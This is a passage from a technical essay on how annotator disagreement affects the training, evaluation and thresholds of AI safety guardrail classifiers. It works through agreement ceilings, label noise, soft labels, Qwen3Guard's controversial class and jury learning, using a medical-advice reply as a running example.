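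best expected match = average of max(p, 1 − p) over all replies

A bigger model or more training data can't raise this limit, because nothing in the reply shows which annotator will judge it. Imagine a test of 1,000 replies:

| Replies | Share who call each one unsafe | Best verdict | Expected matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.02 | Safe | 686 |
| 200 | 0.98 | Unsafe | 196 |
| 100 | 0.50 | Either | 50 |
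| 1,000 | | | 932 |

Two annotators chosen at random would agree on 91.5% of these replies, which is a kappa of about 0.78 after correcting for chance. Most teams would be glad to report that. The best possible guard would match a random annotator 93.2% of the time, and 50 of its 68 expected mismatches would be on the contested replies, where no classifier can do better than 50% on average.

Suppose instead that every reply was clear and each annotator carelessly mislabelled about 4.5% of them at random. With the same overall share of unsafe labels, kappa would again be about 0.78, but a majority vote of three annotators would label 99.4% of the replies correctly. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (2018) makes the general point that the same agreement score can accompany very different levels of reliability, since annotators may disagree about the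 items that matter most or those that matter least.

### How far to trust a majority of three

Many contested replies will split annotators unevenly. Suppose 60% of all annotators would call Reply B unsafe because they read "People on warfarin are usually told to use paracetamol" as medical advice. A panel of three would reach that majority view when at least two of its members share it, which happens 64.8% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). Two such panels, working independently, would agree 54.4% of the time (0.648² + 0.352²). A company would need a panel of about 65 annotators to find the majority view 95% of the time.

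Using different cut-offs for labels and predictions can add a further mismatch. *Bielik Guard* (2026) describes a Polish-language guard that predicts the percentage of annotators who would put a text in a category. Its developers assigned a text to a category if at least 60% of annotators had put it there, but they count a prediction of 50% or more as a "yes". If 55% of annotators call a text hateful and the guard predicts exactly 55%, the prediction counts as a false alarm.

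### Whether agreement is a ceiling

Researchers have often treated agreement between annotators as the upper limit on a classifier's performance. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, quote six statements of this assumption from research on language processing. Neither they nor a professional search service could find a source that established it, but they found six papers describing 20 systems whose scores exceeded the agreement between annotators.

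Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, also argue that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other, and use simulations to show how. Two simulated annotators labelled items partly at random, with probabilities that depended on a single number, and each labelled half of the training data. A simple model trained on their labels reached an average F1 of 0.67 against the annotators, compared with 0.58 between the annotators themselves. The model scored higher because it always chose the more likely label, while each annotator sometimes chose the other one.

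They then made the annotators more consistent, gave them different thresholds, hid some relevant information from the model and added noise to its predictions. The model still did better in 46 of 54 combinations. In the eight where it did worse, the annotators used information hidden from the model, and in seven of those its predictions were also noisy.

The formula for the best match, max(p, 1 − p), also shows that a guard can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. Two annotators agree on a reply with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never more than max(p, 1 − p). When p is 0.6, for example, two annotators agree 52% of the time, but a guard that always gives the majority verdict matches 60% of annotators.

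There is some evidence for the ceiling. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, proposed that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound, and in three of their datasets the classifier seemed to stop improving near that level. But a classifier may also stop there because it is too simple for the task. Boguslav and Cohen's combined data include 20 cases in which systems passed the supposed ceiling, though the median system scored about 0.14 below the annotators' agreement.

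Some of the quoted statements also make a weaker claim. Resnik and Lin wrote that agreement sets the "upper limit on our ability to measure automated performance". This is easier to defend, because a test with many contested labels may not distinguish a very good guard from a slightly better one. *SemClinBr*, a paper on Portuguese-language clinical notes, quotes Roberts and colleagues, who seem about right to treat agreement as a sign of how hard a task is.

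### One annotator, a majority or a true answer

Part of the dispute arises because "accuracy" can mean matching different things. In the test of 1,000 replies, the best possible results are:

| What the guard has to match | 900 clear replies | 100 contested, p = 0.5 | 100 contested, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random annotator | 98% | 50% | 60% |
| The majority of a new panel of three | 99.9% | 50% | 64.8% |
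| The majority of all annotators | 100% | No majority exists | 100% |
| A true answer, if there is one | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When a reply is clear, a classifier can match a panel's majority label more easily than one person's label, because the majority outvotes individual mistakes. Voting doesn't help when annotators are evenly split on a reply.

Disagreement among annotators doesn't limit how accurately a classifier can find a true answer, since annotators can be wrong about it. In one of the cases that Boguslav and Cohen collected, software detected lies in trial recordings with an accuracy higher than the rate at which people agreed about them. This is possible because whether a witness lied doesn't depend on what annotators think. Medical advice may be different. If Reply B has a definite force that annotators can't see, a guard could in principle classify it correctly while half of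 them got it wrong. If its force is indeterminate, there is no true answer for the guard to find, unless the policy text supplies one by some other test.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) considers tasks whose true answers nobody can observe. It argues that a classifier's accuracy against merged human labels can serve as a lower bound on its true accuracy, so the classifier may be better than its score suggests. However, this bound can't hold for every kind of human error.

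### Random and systematic errors

Random errors make a good guard look worse. If a guard is right about a share a of the replies, and a share ε of the test labels are randomly wrong, its measured accuracy is:

measured accuracy = ε + a(1 − 2ε)

With 5% of the labels swapped at random, a guard that is right 98% of the time scores 93.2%, and one that is right 93% of the time scores 88.7%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 4.5, but the better guard stays ahead on average. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for models that handle images and text, uses the same reasoning to rule out random label swaps as the cause of a gap it measured. It acknowledges that errors related to the models' scores could have enlarged that gap.

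Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, simulated the errors of careless and biased annotators. They generated 3,000 items with known labels, added errors to the labels, and trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items. They then tested it on the remaining 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the real ones. When the errors were random, the network was more accurate than its score on the corrupted labels suggested. It had learned to predict the real labels despite the errors, but the corrupted test labels made some of its correct predictions count as mistakes.

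The result was very different when the simulated annotators overused one of the five labels. The network learned to overuse it too, and the test counted these shared mistakes as correct. Researchers commonly consider a kappa of 0.8 good and 0.67 tolerable. When the network had strong clues to the right label, its score became misleadingly high only when kappa was below about 0.55, but with weak clues this could happen even when kappa was above 0.8.

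A guardrail team could easily make this mistake if its policy permits reports of common practice but its annotators habitually flag any reply that names a drug. A guard trained on their labels will block Reply B, and a test that uses their labels will count the block as correct. Real annotators do have habits like this. Jafari and colleagues found that one psychiatrist gave almost every reply the same score. A model could have learned to copy those scores without learning anything about the replies.

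Language models used as annotators can also have strong labelling tendencies. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku model labelled about 1.25 million comments from news sites and flagged 22.3% of them. It flagged 65.1% of the comments that people had labelled as toxic and 18.8% of the rest, which implies that people had labelled only 7% or 8% as toxic. Kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.25. The human labels may be wrong in places, but a guard trained and tested on Haiku's labels could flag nearly three times as many comments as people did without any drop in its measured accuracy.

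*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller bias in the same direction. Three of its authors checked the verdicts of an automated safety judge. On average, they relabelled as safe 11.33% of the replies the judge had called unsafe, but disagreed with only 1.67% of its "safe" verdicts. They also disagreed with each other, with one relabelling 5 of the 76 "unsafe" replies as safe and another relabelling 15.

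Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for such patterns by taking only the items on which two annotators disagree and checking whether their labels are still related. This check is useless when there are only two labels, because on every disputed item one annotator said "safe" and the other said "unsafe". A guardrail team can instead count how often each annotator said "unsafe" on those items. If one annotator did so in nine of every ten disagreements, the two are probably applying different standards.

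Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, propose a model between the two kinds of error, in which annotators always agree on easy items and label hard ones by coin toss. Some of their agreements on hard items are therefore luck. If two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items and use both labels equally often, kappa is 0.8, yet as many as 125 of the agreed labels could be coin tosses (with 95% confidence). Five annotators seldom all agree by luck, so the items on which they do can include fewer chance agreements, even if kappa over the whole set is only about 0.64.

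Hard items also tend to resemble one another, so more data doesn't necessarily cancel out the errors as it would if they were random. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman cite a study in which a classifier trained on one annotator's labels matched that person's test labels much better than another annotator's. They recommend testing only on items that annotators agree about, because nobody can determine the correct label for the others. This gives a fairer comparison between classifiers, but it excludes replies like B, which would still occur when people use the guard.

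### Correcting scores for disagreement

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, keep the contested items and try to remove only the annotators' slips. They compare a classifier with each annotator's "primary label", meaning the one that person would give most often if they labelled the item many times. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the rate r at which annotators contradict themselves when they see the same item twice. The chance f that a label differs from the annotator's primary label is then (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.
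2. Correct the observed split. With two labels, a share p becomes (p − f) / (1 − 2f), or zero if the result is negative.
3. Draw about ten labels for each item from the corrected split.
4. Score the classifier against all of these labels.

Gordon and colleagues applied this to Jigsaw, a set of 1.8 million online comments labelled for toxicity. For comments that 55% to 60% of annotators had called toxic, r was 0.291, so f was 0.176. The formula then changes a 60 to 40 split to about 65 to 35. (Their worked example gives 54% and 28%, which do not follow from the formula.) An even split stays even whatever f is. If slips explain all of the stray 2% in the test of 1,000 replies, the correction would raise the best possible match from 93.2% to 95%, but the contested replies would still be evenly split.

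The corrections to published scores were large. A popular toxicity model had a ROC AUC of 0.973, meaning that it would score a random toxic comment above a random harmless one 97.3% of the time. Against the corrected labels, this fell to 0.726, close to the 0.734 scored by an "oracle" that always gave the majority label. The model is now outdated, but a newer one tested on the same annotators' judgments would face the same disagreement. Annotators disagreed little when choosing which sense of a word a sentence uses, and on that task the oracle was still 99.7% accurate after the correction.

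The oracle's scores are an upper limit for accuracy but not for every measure, although Gordon and colleagues describe them as the highest that any classifier could reach. A model that ranked comments by how many people object to them could have a higher ROC AUC than an oracle that outputs only yes or no. Their real model also had slightly higher recall than the oracle (0.499 versus 0.494).

The correction is also approximate. Gordon and colleagues checked it on 577 comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times, and it moved measured accuracy only 27.4% of the way towards the figure based on those repeated labels. The oracle's ROC AUC was 0.806 when they estimated f from patterns across annotators and 0.734 when they estimated it from repeated labels.

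If a company has someone whose reading of the policy counts as final, it can reasonably object to lowering its guard's score when annotators disagree with the guard, because the guard is supposed to apply the policy, not match as many annotators as possible. A company that uses majority votes because it has no such person has little basis for objecting when annotators' disagreement lowers the score, even when they were outvoted.

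### Doubtful labels in guardrail benchmarks

Recent audits suggest that guardrail test sets contain many doubtful labels. For *CourtGuard*, three people rechecked items from two widely used sets, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, and changed a label when all three agreed that it was wrong. They reversed roughly one label in seven in these small samples. They rechecked only items that the paper's own tool had flagged, so the audit could not find wrong labels on items the tool had passed, and the rate may not apply to the full sets. The rate is still surprising for ToxicChat, whose four annotators had agreed on 96.11% of a pilot set, according to *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025).

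A label can be doubtful without being wrong. Oesterling and colleagues list items that have a single verdict in BeaverTails but divided their language-model annotators, including a question about what it costs to bribe a high school referee. They attribute such splits to features such as a harmless reply to a harmful question, or a reply that sounds like a refusal but helps anyway.

Category labels seem to be less stable than safe-or-unsafe verdicts. For *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of recorded actions by AI agents, five team members checked every label. They changed five verdicts but made 165 corrections to the finer labels of 129 unsafe records, such as the source of the risk or the way the agent failed. The reviewers judged whether each existing label had enough support, so they may have accepted labels they would not have chosen themselves.

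Later benchmarks often reuse these labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which covers seven general benchmarks rather than guardrail tests, traces many wrong labels to older datasets that benchmark makers copied without checking. It also finds ambiguous items with no single defensible answer. As models improve, mislabelled and ambiguous items make up a larger share of their remaining errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image recognition, automated judges considered the image mislabelled in 31% to 37% of the five best models' errors on one benchmark.

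### Rankings within the noise

Guards often have similar accuracy. In *CourtGuard*'s comparison of 21 systems, 11 had an average accuracy between 0.84 and 0.87. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculated how much the scores of two equally good systems can differ by chance. If R test labels are coin tosses and each system's answers on those items are as good as random, the difference in their numbers of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(R/2). Twice that figure is a reasonable margin for chance. The margins below assume that 10% of the items are contested, as in the test of 1,000 replies, and the sizes of the three full test sets come from *ExpGuard* (2026).

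| Test | Items | Contested items, if 10% | Gap that luck could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CourtGuard*'s BeaverTails sample | 180 | 18 | 3.3 points |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,680 | 168 | 1.1 points |
| ToxicChat | 2,853 | 285 | 0.8 points |
| BeaverTails | 3,021 | 302 | 0.8 points |

A one-point lead on a small sample means very little, because it may be due to chance. A larger test reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct for a labelling habit that the annotators share. A guard with the same habit will lead the ranking however many items the test contains.

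*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models and dedicated guards on about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks. The ranking of the main models stayed almost the same with half as many items, which is good evidence that the choice of items did not determine the ranking. But the labels stayed the same throughout, so the result doesn't show whether the ranking would hold with labels from other annotators. Hu also left out the items that people had rated in the middle of one benchmark's five-point toxicity scale, which probably included many of the contested ones.

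### Thresholds, blocked information and missed advice

Contested replies strongly influence where a team sets its threshold. In the test of 1,000 replies, a well-calibrated guard would score the 100 contested ones at about 0.5. A threshold of 0.4 would block them all, and a threshold of 0.6 would let them all through. Either way, the guard would be expected to match a random annotator on 93.2% of the test replies.

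A team that chooses between these thresholds by accuracy leaves the result to chance. If 55 of the 100 contested labels are "unsafe", the lower threshold scores one percentage point higher. If the next group of annotators labels only 45 "unsafe", the higher threshold scores better by the same margin. F1 more predictably favors the lower threshold. It is about 0.88 if the guard blocks the contested replies and 0.85 if it passes them, because F1 gives no credit for correctly passing a safe reply. A team that tunes its guard for F1 may therefore block replies like B without having decided that it should.

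Overconfident guards make the problem harder to see by giving contested replies scores near 0 or 1. Hu found that all six general-purpose models were overconfident. Rescaling each model's scores with a single number reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 but did not change any verdict.

If the contested replies are about health, the lower threshold blocks information that half the annotators think the policy permits, and the higher one lets through what the other half consider advice. Guards with similar accuracy can make different mistakes, as GPT-4o and Llama 3 did on health advice. In Hu's results, Qwen2.5-32B had an accuracy of 86.4% and GPT-5.4-mini 85.6%. Qwen flagged 18.6% of the harmless items and missed 8.7% of the harmful ones, while GPT-5.4-mini flagged 9.7% and missed 19.4%. A pharmacy that wanted its chatbot to answer ordinary questions might prefer GPT-5.4-mini,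 and a company worried about liability for medical advice might prefer Qwen.

A company can avoid the choice by sending replies the classifier is unsure about to a human reviewer. Hu found that setting aside the items a model was least confident about lowered the error rate on the rest for every model tested. When annotators would split evenly on a reply, though, the reviewer is only one more annotator, and a second reviewer would disagree half the time.

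## Training on soft labels

When annotators disagree about a reply, a developer can preserve the disagreement in the training data by using soft labels. If two of five annotators call Reply B ("People on warfarin are usually told to use paracetamol") unsafe, its majority label is 0, or "safe", but its soft label is 0.4. A guard trained on soft labels learns to estimate the share of annotators who would call a reply unsafe, instead of predicting the majority label as an ordinary guard does.

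### The loss and the scores

The training itself changes very little. Most classifiers already learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is high when they give a low probability to the correct label. If a share p of annotators call a reply unsafe, and the guard gives it a probability q of being unsafe, then:

cross-entropy = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln (1 − q)

A majority label makes p either 0 or 1, so training pushes q towards that value. With a soft label, cross-entropy is lowest when q equals p. A team can keep its old training code by using the method described in *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), which draws one label per item at random before each pass through the data, in proportion to the votes. Reply B would then count as "unsafe" in about two passes out of five, and training would still minimise the same soft-label cross-entropy on average.

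Cross-entropy can also serve as a score for the finished guard, but some researchers prefer to measure the gap between q and p directly. With two labels, a common form of the Brier score is 2(q − p)², and the Manhattan distance is 2|q − p|. Here are the scores of two guards on Reply B, where p is 0.4 and lower is better:

| Score | Guard with q = 0.05 | Guard with q = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy against the majority label | 0.05 | 0.51 |
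| Cross-entropy against the share | 1.23 | 0.67 |
| Brier score against the share | 0.245 | 0 |
| Manhattan distance from the share | 0.70 | 0 |

Both guards would pass the reply at a threshold of 0.5, so their accuracy on it is the same. The confident guard does better against the majority label, while the guard that matches the annotators does better on the other three scores. One drawback of cross-entropy is that a perfect prediction doesn't score 0 when annotators disagree. A guard that gave a probability of 0.3 to a reply that everyone accepts would score 0.36, which looks better than the score of a perfect prediction for Reply B.

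### Early results and the 2025 shared task

Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, tested the idea on photographs. They took trained image classifiers and trained them further on either the standard labels or the shares of people who had chosen each label. The human shares gave the lowest cross-entropy on new images, so the classifiers were less often confidently wrong.

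In 2021, Fornaciari and colleagues applied soft labels to text by training a model to predict both the majority label and the share of annotators who chose each label. They thought this was most likely to help with ambiguous items. According to *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023), a 2021 survey by Uma and colleagues distinguished four approaches: merging the labels, discarding disputed items, learning the distribution, and training on several objectives at once.

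Researchers have since compared methods in a series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third, in which 15 teams predicted how annotators had divided over sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. The organisers replaced cross-entropy with distances between distributions because earlier work had found that cross-entropy behaved counterintuitively.

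On the irony data, the best system had an average Manhattan distance of 0.422, compared with 0.518 for a baseline that predicted the same distribution for every item. Halving these distances gives the average error in the predicted share of annotators who call a remark ironic, which was 21 percentage points for the best system and 26 for the baseline. The improvement is modest, but much of the remaining error may be unavoidable because each item had about five labels. If 30% of all annotators would call a remark ironic, the share in a random panel of five would differ from 30% by 17 points on average.

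The best systems did much better on the paraphrase and inference data, where they cut the baseline's distance by 70% and 61%. A guard could hardly match this, because the winning system also used the annotators' written explanations of their labels, and a reply that a chatbot has just produced has no such explanations. The three leading systems overall first predicted individual annotators' labels and then combined them. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), whose system came second, still consider direct training on label distributions promising.

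### Tests on abusive and unsafe text

None of those four tasks concerned safety, but three studies from 2026 trained models on abusive text, first with majority labels and then with soft labels. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, used 9,553 Instagram comments that annotators had graded for the severity of cyberbullying. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects and had native speakers label them for sexism. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, used HateXplain, a dataset of posts labelled hateful, offensive or normal.

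Two studies of other kinds of data help interpret the results. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) mainly used sentence pairs with 100 labels each. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) used tasks involving inference, politeness and photographs.

| Source | Task and labels per item | Match with the majority label, hard → soft | Distance from the annotators' shares, hard → soft |
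|---|---|---|---|
| Bisharat and colleagues | Cyberbullying, 5 | F1 0.685 → 0.696 | Brier 0.294 → 0.155 |
| Bazaid and Zubiaga | Sexism, 3 | F1 0.765 → 0.774 | Manhattan 0.496 → 0.462 |
| Muhumuza and colleagues | Hate speech, 3 | Accuracy 69.1% → 69.1% | – |
| Kohli | Inference, 100 | Accuracy 76.9% → 77.8% | Brier 0.118 → 0.079 |
| Singh and colleagues | Politeness, about 7 | Accuracy 52.0% → 52.0% | KL 0.430 → 0.361 |

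The last row uses KL divergence, which is cross-entropy minus the score of a perfect prediction. Singh and colleagues report that soft labels lowered it by 32% on average, but in their own figures it fell by 32% for photographs, 13% for inference and 16% for politeness.

Soft labels barely changed accuracy. This is expected, because a guard that gives Reply B a probability of 0.4 passes it, just as a guard that gives it 0.05 does. The clearest exception is the inference test by Singh and colleagues, in which accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3%. Some gains in accuracy may also come from collecting more labels, which makes the majority label more reliable. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates this effect from that of soft labels and finds that soft labels help more when the data are more ambiguous.

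The gains in calibration are larger, but most of them don't require soft labels. Bisharat and colleagues made their majority-trained model less confident with temperature scaling, the single-number rescaling that Hu also used. This lowered the Brier score from 0.294 to 0.182 without any information about how the annotators' votes split. A 12-parameter adjustment fitted to the vote shares lowered it to 0.144, and retraining on the shares before making the same adjustment lowered it to 0.137. The best possible score was about 0.069, because five votes are only a sample of what annotators think. On two other datasets, one about abuse, temperature scaling again produced most of the improvement.

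Kohli found that model uncertainty tracked disagreement between people more closely with soft labels (a correlation of 0.64) than with temperature scaling (0.49) or label smoothing (no higher than 0.49), which adds the same amount of doubt to every training label. A uniform adjustment can lower a guard's confidence overall but can't train it to recognise which replies are contested. Kohli also found that soft labels scored worse than majority labels on expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration (0.098 against 0.036). This measure compares a model's confidence with the majority label, so it penalises a guard for giving 0.6 to a reply that 60% of annotators call unsafe.

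Results for finding contested items were weaker in the studies of abusive text. Bisharat and colleagues used their model's uncertainty to tell contested comments from clear ones, but it did little better than chance. The soft-label models of Bazaid and Zubiaga ranked a contested comment above a unanimous one 60% to 66% of the time, compared with 59% to 60% for a simple model based on word frequencies. In most of their comparisons, soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones, which would also happen if a model became less confident on every comment.

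These results may be too pessimistic, because only three or five votes determined whether a comment counted as "contested". Kohli found that disagreement among three annotators correlated at 0.44 with disagreement among all 100. Even a model that predicted exactly which comments divide the public would therefore have scored poorly in these tests. Kohli's smaller experiment on DICES, using 990 chatbot conversations with at least 58 safety ratings each, supports this explanation. In that experiment, the correlation rose from 0.44 with majority labels to 0.77 with soft labels from 58 raters. It is the closest of these tests to guardrail work, though Kohli calls it exploratory.

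There is less evidence on robustness. Peterson and colleagues tested their models on new images, and Singh and colleagues found that models trained on soft labels took longer to overfit. The three studies of abusive text trained and tested their models on comments from the same collections, so they provide little evidence of how the models would perform on unfamiliar content.

None of these studies trained a dedicated guardrail on the share of annotators who chose each label. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Reconstructed* that existing guards are overconfident. Developers of these guards could start by recalibrating them, which takes few labels. Bisharat and colleagues fitted their 12-parameter adjustment almost as well with one label per comment as with five.

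### Blocking a reply that the majority accepts

Calibration matters most when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose a company considers a missed harm four times as bad as a wrong block. If a reply has a probability p of being harmful, passing it has an expected cost of 4p and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Blocking is cheaper when 4p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 0.2. More generally:

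threshold = cost of a wrong block / (cost of a wrong block + cost of a missed harm)

For Reply B, with p at 0.4, the expected loss is 1.6 from passing and 0.6 from blocking, so the company should block it even though three of the five annotators call it safe. The company should also block the 100 evenly split replies in the imagined test of 1,000, where accuracy gave no reason to prefer either verdict, because the expected loss is 50 from blocking them all and 200 from passing them all.

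The calculation treats the share of annotators who object as the probability of harm. This is reasonable if each annotator is an imperfect judge of some fact. But if Reply B has no definite force, there is no fact about its force for annotators to get wrong, and the threshold becomes a voting rule that lets just over a fifth of them veto a reply. A company might want that rule for encouragement of self-harm but not for advice about headaches.

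A guard trained on majority labels shouldn't use the same threshold, even if it is perfectly calibrated to those labels. When 20% of annotators would object to a reply, a panel of five has an unsafe majority only about 6% of the time. A guard that estimated these majorities perfectly and blocked above 0.2 would block only replies that at least about a third of annotators objected to, while its operator would think it was blocking any reply that more than one in five objected to.

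### How far to trust five votes

The share itself is only an estimate. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With five annotators and p at 0.4, the standard error is about 0.22. A 95% interval for Reply B runs from roughly 0.12 to 0.77, so two objections out of five don't establish that the true share is above 0.2. If the true share is 0.4, a panel of five will produce one objection or none about a third of the time, which puts the reply at or below the threshold. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 96 annotators.

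Some researchers adjust the shares from small samples towards 0.5. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, replaces k objections out of N with (k + 1)/(N + 2) when it scores classifiers against split votes. Reply B would move from 0.40 to 0.43. A reply that all three of its annotators accept would move from 0 to 0.2, which is the company's threshold. The formula assumes that every share is equally likely before any votes are counted, which is a poor fit for ordinary traffic, where most replies are plainly harmless.

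Small panels are less of a problem for training than for judging a single reply, because a guard learns from many similar replies and the chance errors partly cancel out. In Kohli's DICES experiment, using three raters per conversation instead of all 58 kept 90% of the improvement in KL divergence, but only 62% of the improvement in finding the conversations that divided people. Using ten raters kept 96% and 83%. A few labels per item are therefore enough if a team only wants sensible probabilities, but it needs more to find contested replies to send to reviewers.

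### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" class

Some guards use a middle category instead of a share. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard that labels content safe, unsafe or controversial. "Controversial" covers content whose harmfulness depends on context or is open to disagreement across applications. An operator can treat this content as unsafe in a strict mode or as safe in a loose one.

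The team created most of the "controversial" labels from disagreements between models, although the name suggests that people disagreed about the content. It divided its training data into two halves. On each half it trained a strict model and a loose one, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, and then applied both to the other half. It labelled an item "controversial" when their verdicts conflicted. The team's report is inconsistent about which proportions make a model strict. Reply B would get the label if it lay near the models' boundary between safe and unsafe, whether or not human readers disagreed about it.

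The middle class did help the guard to fit tests with different policies. The team compared versions of its medium-sized guard with and without the class, and these are the F1 scores on four sets of prompts:

| Test | No middle class | Controversial counts as unsafe | Controversial counts as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Aegis | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
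| Aegis 2.0 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The right mode raised the first three scores considerably, and the wrong one lowered them. Gains were smaller on chatbots' replies, where the better mode added more than 0.03 on only one of seven tests.

The guard's headline averages are inflated because the Qwen Team picked the better mode for each test after seeing the scores. The largest version averages 0.90 on English prompts this way. In either mode alone it would average about 0.86, slightly below the 0.87 of PolyGuard, which has no such choice. An operator that knows its own policy can fairly choose a mode in advance, so the class is useful as a setting. But every doubtful reply gets the same label, so a company can't set a blocking threshold of 0.2 for one category and 0.6 for another.

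### What a share of one half leaves out

Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their labels is the correct training target, not a noisy estimate of one. The argument depends largely on whether the disagreement is legitimate. A share of 0.5 can result from careless work, a vague rule, an utterance with more than one force or a clash of values, and the cause cannot be identified from the number alone.

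Carelessness doesn't fully explain why annotators disagreed in the studies of abusive text. Bazaid and Zubiaga's nine annotators were right on at least 95% of the clear test items and repeated their own earlier labels 93% of the time. Yet one of the three who labelled the Moroccan comments called 55% of them sexist and another only 33%. Muhumuza and colleagues compared the words that annotators had highlighted as reasons for their labels in posts that some called "hateful" and others "offensive". Annotators who chose different labels had highlighted much the same words as those who agreed. They had apparently noticed the same evidence but set the boundary between the labels differently. The highlights don't show whether this was because of the rule, the force of the post or the annotators' values.

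Careless labels cause more errors when the threshold is low. If annotators object to harmless replies 10% of the time, at random, about 8% of harmless replies will get at least two objections from a panel of five, which puts them above a threshold of 0.2. A majority vote would mislabel fewer than 1%. Training on many replies would average out these random errors, but not a bias that the annotators share.

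The best reply to the objection is that a company can act on doubt without knowing its source. Suppose a human review costs 0.3 times as much as a wrong block and always finds the right answer. With the earlier costs, review is the cheapest choice when p is between 0.075 and 0.7, so Reply B would go to a reviewer instead of being blocked. But soft labels may not improve the choice of what to review. Bisharat and colleagues sent the least certain 30% of comments to people. Accuracy on the rest was 77.0% when they chose comments by the model's confidence alone and 77.2% when they also used perfect knowledge of the annotators' split, a difference that could be due to chance.

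Whether a reviewer can find the right answer also depends on the cause of the disagreement. A reviewer can correct a careless label, and someone with authority over the policy can settle a vague rule. If Reply B really has two forces, however, another review will not remove one of them. Adding a warning is then better than further review, because telling the user to check with a pharmacist is useful whether she takes the reply as information or as advice.

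## Modelling individual annotators

A soft label of 0.4 for Reply B ("People on warfarin are usually told to use paracetamol") shows that two of five annotators called it unsafe, but not which two. A company might care whether they were pharmacists, patients or people who label nearly everything unsafe. Perspectivist methods keep each annotator's labels separate and train a model to predict how each person would judge a new text. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) summarises the view behind these methods, which is that labels should reflect the judgments of particular people and need not converge on a consensus.

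### Predicting each annotator's label

Many annotators label too few texts to train a separate model for each of them. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, instead used one language model for all the annotators, with a separate output layer, or "head", for each. They trained the shared part on everyone's labels and each head only on its own annotator's. The system's final label is the majority vote of the heads.

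They tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. F1 against the majority label was 0.595 for the heads, 0.573 for a model trained on majority labels and 0.535 for 18 separate models. The kinds of mistakes differed more than the scores did. The heads caught fewer of the hateful posts than the majority-trained model (60% against 69%), but more of their flags were right (59% against 50%). This would not be an improvement for a company mainly worried about missed harms, although it could flag a post whenever a third of the heads label it hateful, instead of requiring a majority.

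The heads' predictions also differed more often on posts that had divided the annotators, so these differences could help select posts for human review. But Davani and colleagues trained another model to predict how much annotators would disagree, without modelling them individually, and its predictions tracked their actual disagreement about as well (a correlation of 0.47). A company that only wants to find contested replies therefore doesn't need to know which annotator objected to which reply.

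Another design represents each annotator by an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns during training and combines with the text. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, added one embedding for the annotator and another that averages the labels this person gave elsewhere. Accuracy rose by 4% to 17% on four datasets with more than 50 annotators each, but by less than two percentage points on a fifth, which concerned hate speech. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group. This predicted labels better than either majority voting or one model per annotator, and needed fewer resources to train than the individual models.

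### Jury learning

These methods predict many opinions but still need a way to combine them. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose whose opinions count. The system models every annotator in a dataset, and the developer fills a jury, normally of twelve, by specifying individual annotators or traits.

Suppose a pharmacy company wants to know whether Reply B is medical advice, and its annotators include ten pharmacists and ten patients who take warfarin. We use a jury of three to keep the arithmetic simple.

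1. The company gives one seat to a pharmacist and two to patients.
2. The model predicts how each annotator would label Reply B, which none of them has seen. Say it predicts that three of the ten pharmacists and seven of the ten patients would call it advice.
3. The system draws one pharmacist and two patients at random and takes the majority of their predicted votes.
4. It repeats the draw many times. With these numbers, about 61% of the juries find that the reply is advice.
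5. The verdict is that of the median jury, so the guard labels Reply B "advice". The developer can also see how the juries split and how each juror voted.
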